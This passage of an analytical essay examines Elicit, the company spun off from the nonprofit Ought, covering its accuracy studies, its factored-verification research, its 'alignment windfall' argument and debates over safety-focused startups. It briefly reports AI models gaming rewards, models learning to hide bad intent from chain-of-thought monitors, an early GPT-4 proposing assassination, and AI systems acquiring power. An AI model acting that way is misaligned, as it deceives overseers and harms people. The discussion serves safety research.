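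The near tie with ChatGPT matters for Ought's argument because it suggests that Elicit's more structured approach added little accuracy in 2024. The study was too small to rule out an advantage of several percentage points, and it predates the new language. Structure could also be useful even if it only made answers easier to check.

A 2025 study by Lagisz, Mizuno and colleagues, *Using Elicit AI research assistant for data extraction in systematic reviews*, also raises doubts about that benefit. Using free access provided by Elicit, the team repeated the same extractions from different accounts. The extracted values agreed 90% of the time, but the supporting quotes matched in only 46% of cases and the stated reasoning in 30%. In the "high-accuracy" mode, none of the reasoning matched. Differently worded explanations can both be sound, and a supporting quote is still useful. But if the stated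 reasoning varies this much while the answer stays the same, a user should not assume that it describes how Elicit reached the answer. The tests were also done too early to assess the system that Byun described in June 2026.

### Published research

The company made its clearest contribution to alignment research early, with *Factored Verification* (George and Stuhlmüller, 2023). The paper applied factored cognition to hallucinations, claims in a model's summary that its sources do not support. The method splits a summary into claims, has a model estimate the probability that the source supports each one, and multiplies these probabilities to estimate whether the whole summary is correct. If a summary makes three claims with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, its score is about 0.65. The model can then revise the summary using the criticisms of the claims that failed.

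Splitting up the task raised ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test of spotting hallucinations from 61.2% to 71.2%. GPT-4, a stronger model, improved only from 75.5% to 76.2%. Decomposition may matter less as models improve, but it still helped GPT-4 correct mistakes. George and Stuhlmüller estimated that GPT-4's summaries of scientific abstracts contained 0.84 hallucinations on average, and that revision with the separate criticisms cut this to 0.46. When they asked GPT-4 to find and fix its own errors without this process, the number rose.

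The researchers presented the method as a step towards supervising models that know more than their supervisors. They had met this difficulty themselves, since the non-expert contractors they hired agreed only 38% of the time on which claims were unsupported. The automatic checker was also imperfect, and the researchers agreed with only about two-thirds of GPT-4's objections. The paper appeared within weeks of the separation, so they probably did much of the work while still at Ought.

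Elicit's later writing on safety consists mostly of essays. The most technical is *Against RL*, from January 2025, which criticises reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. The essay argues that the method learns little from each example, pushes models towards reasoning that people can't read, and encourages them to game the reward. It proposes that AI systems should instead deliberate about how each piece of evidence should change their beliefs. A product team does this when it works out whether a new feature failed because of its design, its performance or a lack of demand. The essay includes no experiments and leaves open how to build such a system.

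Elicit's current work on world models is a partial attempt at the research agenda. World models are explicit records of the information a system has about a subject, such as a diagram of causes or a spreadsheet. People can inspect them, and AI models can update them as they process more papers. Stuhlmüller called this ongoing research and did not claim to have solved the problem. Most of the other technical posts on Elicit's blog are about testing the product. The company may well do research it doesn't publish, but other developers can't use unpublished work to make their systems safer.

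### Adoption by other developers

Ought had hoped that rivals would copy a successful product out of self-interest, but by Stuhlmüller's account they have mostly not done so in how they train their models. He told The Cognitive Revolution that all the models are trained on outcomes. He believes developers often grade a model's final answer against a list of criteria, some of them about the quality of its reasoning, but do little to judge whether its process should lead to the right answer. He stressed that he was speculating, since he doesn't work inside those companies.

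Developers also have a safety reason to avoid rewarding reasoning that looks good. Labenz pointed out that many plans for controlling advanced AI depend on reading a model's chain of thought for signs of bad intent. A model rewarded this way may learn to keep the bad behaviour and stop writing about it, which is a serious objection to this form of process supervision. Elicit's approach largely avoids the problem by controlling which steps run and leaving the model's private reasoning alone.

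That part of the approach may be spreading. Stuhlmüller said Anthropic had recently launched a workflows feature with similar properties, though he had not followed it closely and did not suggest that Anthropic got the idea from Elicit. Developers have a commercial reason to build such features, since customers want agents that finish the work they are given, and can add them without changing how they train the underlying models.

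## How the case is used in the argument over for-profit safety work

Elicit made a general case for commercial safety work in early 2024, a few months after it left Ought. It started from the alignment tax, the extra cost or lost performance that a company accepts to make a system safer. Elicit called the opposite an alignment windfall, and argued that people reduce the risk from AI when they find windfalls and tell other companies about them.

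### Taxes and windfalls

Both terms cover investments that a company expects to help align transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. An investment is a tax if the company expects it to lower profit over the next 3 to 12 months, and a windfall if the company expects it to raise profit in that time. Suppose a company spends $1 million on making its model's reasoning easier to check. If it expects customers to pay an extra $1.3 million for this within a year, the work is a windfall. If it expects the same money only in the third year, the work is a tax, even though it would eventually be profitable and a patient investor might fund it.

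One tax Elicit described was training an image-recognition model to withstand deliberately misleading pictures, which can make it worse at recognising ordinary ones. Another was stopping AI systems from acquiring resources and power when a system that did so would earn more. Its windfalls included factored cognition, tools for seeing what happens inside a model, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. Elicit pointed out that an early version of GPT-4 without this training had suggested targeted assassination as a way to slow down AI. The training was expensive, but it gave OpenAI a model it could sell.

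Human feedback is an odd example for Elicit to choose, because Stuhlmüller had warned in August 2022 that training a whole system on human ratings could end in catastrophe. Elicit conceded in 2024 that the method was far from a complete solution. But if Stuhlmüller's warning was right, a method can be profitable, spread for that reason, and leave developers more dependent on a dangerous kind of training. Elicit's definition would still count such a method as a windfall, because the definition depends only on what the company expects.

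The rest of the argument is about how companies choose what to build. Elicit described startups as a search for new ways to make money. Perhaps 90% of them fail, but the winners are valuable enough that founders and investors keep trying. The potential profits in AI are enormous, so companies will tend to drop whatever costs them money and keep whatever earns it. Governments can change those costs by law, and customers can reward safety, as Volvo's customers did when the company advertised crumple zones and airbags. Someone can also find a safe method that makes money and show companies that it works.

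Elicit offered itself as that demonstration, calling itself "the best example of an alignment windfall that we have today". It argued that its users will pay for accuracy and for answers they can check because they stake their reputations on the claims they make. Elicit was judging itself, and it followed the claim with a link to its job openings.

Elicit also said it would be an "existence proof", a phrase Ought had used in 2022 for the hope that other developers would copy Elicit out of self-interest. Both statements were predictions. Revenue alone can't confirm them, because customers may be paying for a convenient interface or for the strong underlying models. Elicit would have to show that it earns more because it splits up the work, for example by comparing its product with one that uses the same models but doesn't split up the work. The closest comparison is the 2024 study in which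 Elicit and ChatGPT almost tied at data extraction, which gives Elicit's case little support.

### What safety-minded founders add

Elicit argued that ordinary companies may need encouragement to adopt a safe method even if it makes money, because they can only choose among the options they know about. Startups plan for the next month or two and mostly improve whatever already works. A startup that did find a very profitable method would have good reason to keep it secret. Academics are freer to explore and publish, but many can't afford the data and computing power that modern AI research needs.

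Short-sightedness explains less than Elicit suggested. A windfall by definition pays off within a year, so it is among the easiest safety investments for an impatient company to find. But profitable ideas can go unused for a long time. Businesses had taken card payments online since the 1990s, but Stripe, which made this easy for programmers, was not founded until 2010. A safety-minded founder might bring a windfall to market some years before anyone else would. That could matter a great deal if powerful AI is close, but it is a weaker claim than saying that no one else would ever have built the method.

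The point about secrecy is a bigger problem because it applies to Elicit too. A company profits from a windfall whether or not it publicises it, and publicising it helps rivals. So by Elicit's own definitions, publicising a windfall is usually a tax. Elicit did say that a reputation for safety helps a company hire, which might offset part of the disadvantage, and rivals can learn something just by using the product. But it didn't explain why investors would let a company give away details that rivals can't learn from the product, and its published research since the separation has been thin.

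Elicit also supported regulation and did not claim that windfalls would be enough. It wanted several independent layers of defence, each making up for weaknesses in the others. In a comment on the argument, Stuhlmüller proposed another possible windfall, based on a system described by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The system would build interpretable models of the world and use them to estimate how likely an action is to cause harm, but would not act by itself. Stuhlmüller thought that if this worked, it would probably have profitable uses besides monitoring AI. Elicit's later work on world models is broadly similar.

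### Who cites Elicit, and for what

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, gave his view of Elicit in a 2025 discussion there, *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?* Someone setting up Coordinal Research, an organisation for automating safety research, started the discussion and complained of getting contradictory advice from people in the field. Some repeatedly objected that automating research amounts to making AI more capable, and that incentives will lead founders to break their promises to stay away from the frontier. Elicit also automates research, so the same objection could be raised against it.

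Habryka thought almost all startups were good for the world, and that the harmful exceptions were mostly companies that bet on building very powerful AI or on speeding up AI research. He did not think Elicit was "making the world much worse", though he found it "not super obvious" whether it did more good than harm. He had no sense that it was bringing powerful AI much closer, making its arrival more sudden, or using up the political goodwill that coordination would need. He called the image generator Midjourney and the music generator Suno good for the world.

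Another participant told Habryka that he was avoiding the question, which was about startups that are really great for AI safety. Habryka replied that he had taken "net positive" to be about normal companies, and that making a company substantially good for safety was a very different matter. He was therefore judging harm, not whether Elicit had made any progress on alignment. His remark is some evidence that a product can leave a safety nonprofit without becoming dangerous.

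Another commenter in the thread rated startups by type, counting those that work on alignment, interpretability, testing or security as positive, and those that apply AI to one problem without making AI generally more capable as neutral or debatable. The commenter didn't classify Elicit, which would fall in the second group based on its product but in the first based on its stated purpose.

Carol and a colleague at Manifund, a nonprofit platform for funding charitable projects, also cite Elicit in an essay arguing that founders of AI safety organisations should consider the for-profit form more often. They name Elicit and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and other dangerous behaviour, as nonprofits that spun off companies to scale up. This matches the first reason Ought's board gave for the sale.

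Elicit's user numbers don't fit this use of the case well. The number of monthly users grew about twentyfold in the nonprofit's last year or so but only doubled in the company's first year and a half. The company's advantage was that it could pay for growth, since Ought probably couldn't have kept serving that many people on donations.

Apart, a research organisation that runs AI safety hackathons, lists Ought among the further examples in an appendix to *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it*, its overview of commercial opportunities. Apart repeats Ought's description of itself as a product-driven research lab and adds no assessment. The overview mentions new rules expected in 2024 and 2025, so Elicit had probably already left Ought when Apart wrote it.

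None of these writers points to an alignment result from Elicit. Habryka uses it as an example of a company that does little harm, Carol describes it as a nonprofit that wanted to grow, and Apart only includes it in a list.

### The case for safety companies and the charge of mission drift

Elicit and Ought don't come up in most of the general arguments for safety startups. Eric Ho's *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas* (2023), for example, mentions neither. Ho had co-founded RippleMatch, a recruiting company that raised about $80 million, and left it because he was worried about catastrophic risks from AI. He argued that venture capital would let safety organisations grow faster than donations would allow and would attract different people. He guessed that businesses would eventually spend around 5% to 9% of their AI budgets on risk and compliance, which would be enough to support large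 companies.

In one of Ho's ideas, which is close to what Elicit was trying to do, a company would automate some kind of work and do safety research because its product couldn't succeed without it. An AI therapist, for instance, would need research into how people can supervise its conclusions. Ho thought the main difficulty was finding a field where the business depends on the research. Elicit praised his list of ideas but thought many of them were tools built around other companies' AI systems. It expected a larger effect from making safety part of the system that customers pay for.

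Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research replied to Ho with a warning about mission drift. He imagined a company that builds a product only to fund safety research. When it has to choose, it moves its best people to the product, because the product keeps it in business. Investors, status and growth all push it towards profit, with no equally tangible incentive towards safety. In another example, a company starts out testing the most advanced models, then finds far more demand for testing ordinary ones. Each step is easy to justify as helping the mission later, but by then the company may have investors and employees who care only about the product.

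Hobbhahn's warning, though not about Elicit, fits the company's later plan to start with profitable problems close to the ones it ultimately wants to solve. If he is right, even people inside the company might find it hard to tell whether they are drifting away from that goal.

Another commenter replied that Hobbhahn's points all amounted to saying that people do better alignment work when they don't have to worry about profit. That is true, but somebody has to pay them, and Ought faced this problem in 2023. Hobbhahn himself thought safety work could be profitable if the business model really matched the mission, and Carol notes that Apollo later spun off a company of its own.

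Apart had similar worries and advised founders to take investment late so that they keep control. It also advised them not to grow quickly until they had shown that customers want the product, for instance with $1 million in annual revenue, and had tied their income to the safety purpose. Elicit instead took its seed funding before it had significant revenue, and planned to spend part of the funding on a larger team.

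Critics of safety companies make the broader charge that these companies generally abandon safety. One participant in the 2025 discussion wrote that every for-profit started by safety-conscious people had done more harm than good. The participant soon called this too general and limited the claim to companies building general-purpose models at the frontier. Narrow companies with almost no chance of speeding up powerful AI, the participant wrote, were probably good on balance. Elicit seems to be one of these narrow companies, so the revised claim doesn't cover it.

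Some supporters reply that drift can be healthy. A research group with a steady grant can spend years on the wrong problem, whereas a company soon learns if nobody wants its work and has to change course. This argument is good when the customers are the people who benefit. Carol and her co-author explain that it often fails because a company gets paid only for things it can withhold from people who don't pay. A company can withhold access to Elicit, but not published findings about process supervision.

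Some people in this debate advise founders to take revenue if the people who benefit can pay, and to rely on donations only if none of them can. By that test, Elicit belonged in a company, while research meant for the whole field still needed a charity. Ought has hardly operated since the sale.

Carol and her co-author also compare charities and companies numerically. A donor who pays 37% tax can give $100 to a charity at the same personal cost as putting $63 into a company, so the charity gets about 59% more. They say an extra 10% chance of growing tenfold would be worth far more than that. That chance would make an organisation's expected size 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 times as large, a gain of 90%. This is more than 59%, but by less than they suggest, and the comparison holds only if an organisation ten times the size does ten times as much good.

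In a reply, a grantmaker at Longview Philanthropy agreed that founders should consider starting companies but thought the essay neglected the disadvantages of doing so. If much more philanthropic money is coming, the near future may be the easiest time ever to start an ambitious nonprofit. This limits what anyone can learn from the timing of Elicit's separation, because Ought made its choice soon after what was probably its largest donor collapsed.

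People doubted Elicit's purpose before it became a company. Around the end of 2021, someone on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that Elicit seemed really cool but not very related to alignment. Stuhlmüller replied that it tested whether splitting up tasks could keep pace with end-to-end training, and that it would make AI more useful for research on AI policy. If Ought had drifted from alignment by then, it had done so as a nonprofit with no investors. Building a product may have mattered more than becoming a company, which may only have made that step harder to reverse.

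### Whether Elicit speeds up AI development

A tool that helps all researchers will also help those making AI more powerful. In April 2022, a commenter on Stuhlmüller and Byun's post explaining Ought's plans asked whether Elicit might speed up work on AI capabilities more than work on safety. Lorenzo Buonanno raised the same concern in the August question session and asked whether speeding up technology was good in general. Ought doesn't seem to have answered him there.

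Stuhlmüller had already said in April that he expected Elicit to reduce the risk overall, though he accepted that it would contribute something to AI capabilities. He thought it would lead to more and better thinking about catastrophic risks and move developers towards safer ways of building AI. He added that Elicit could only speed up AI research a lot by being extremely useful, in which case it should be extremely useful for safety research too.

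This last point is weaker than it seems. Suppose developers need ten more years of research to build dangerously powerful AI, and Elicit makes every researcher 5% faster. The dangerous AI then arrives after about nine and a half years. Safety researchers will have done the same ten years' worth of work by then, so they are no worse off, but governments will have had about half a year less to prepare. Elicit improves matters in this example only if it helps safety researchers more than it helps AI developers, or changes how the developers work.

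Stuhlmüller recognised this and said Ought would concentrate on supporting safety research, especially conceptual work, though he admitted that it was not yet doing this very well. He also thought it would be surprising if Elicit did much for AI capabilities compared with organisations that pursue them directly. That seems right, and is probably even truer now that Elicit's main commercial customers are drug companies. But having those customers also makes Elicit less likely to do much for safety research.

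In the August session, Yonatan Cale asked a related question about misuse. Ought had said it wanted AI to be better at reasoning than at things like military robotics, and Cale asked why good reasoning couldn't be used to plan military robots. Stuhlmüller replied that a tool made for one purpose is usually less useful for other purposes than tools made for those purposes. Cale agreed, but pointed out that high-quality reasoning is about as general a purpose as there is.

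Stuhlmüller's other answer was that Ought could monitor and restrict use. That would work for Ought's own product but not for a rival's copy, and Ought hoped that rivals would copy it. Rivals might well copy the parts that make research faster and leave out the restrictions.

Ought, a nonprofit, promised in April 2022 to study Elicit's effects and to change its plans if the harms outweighed the benefits. Elicit's directors could still do the same now that it is a company, but they would have to explain to investors why they were holding back a product that people wanted to buy.
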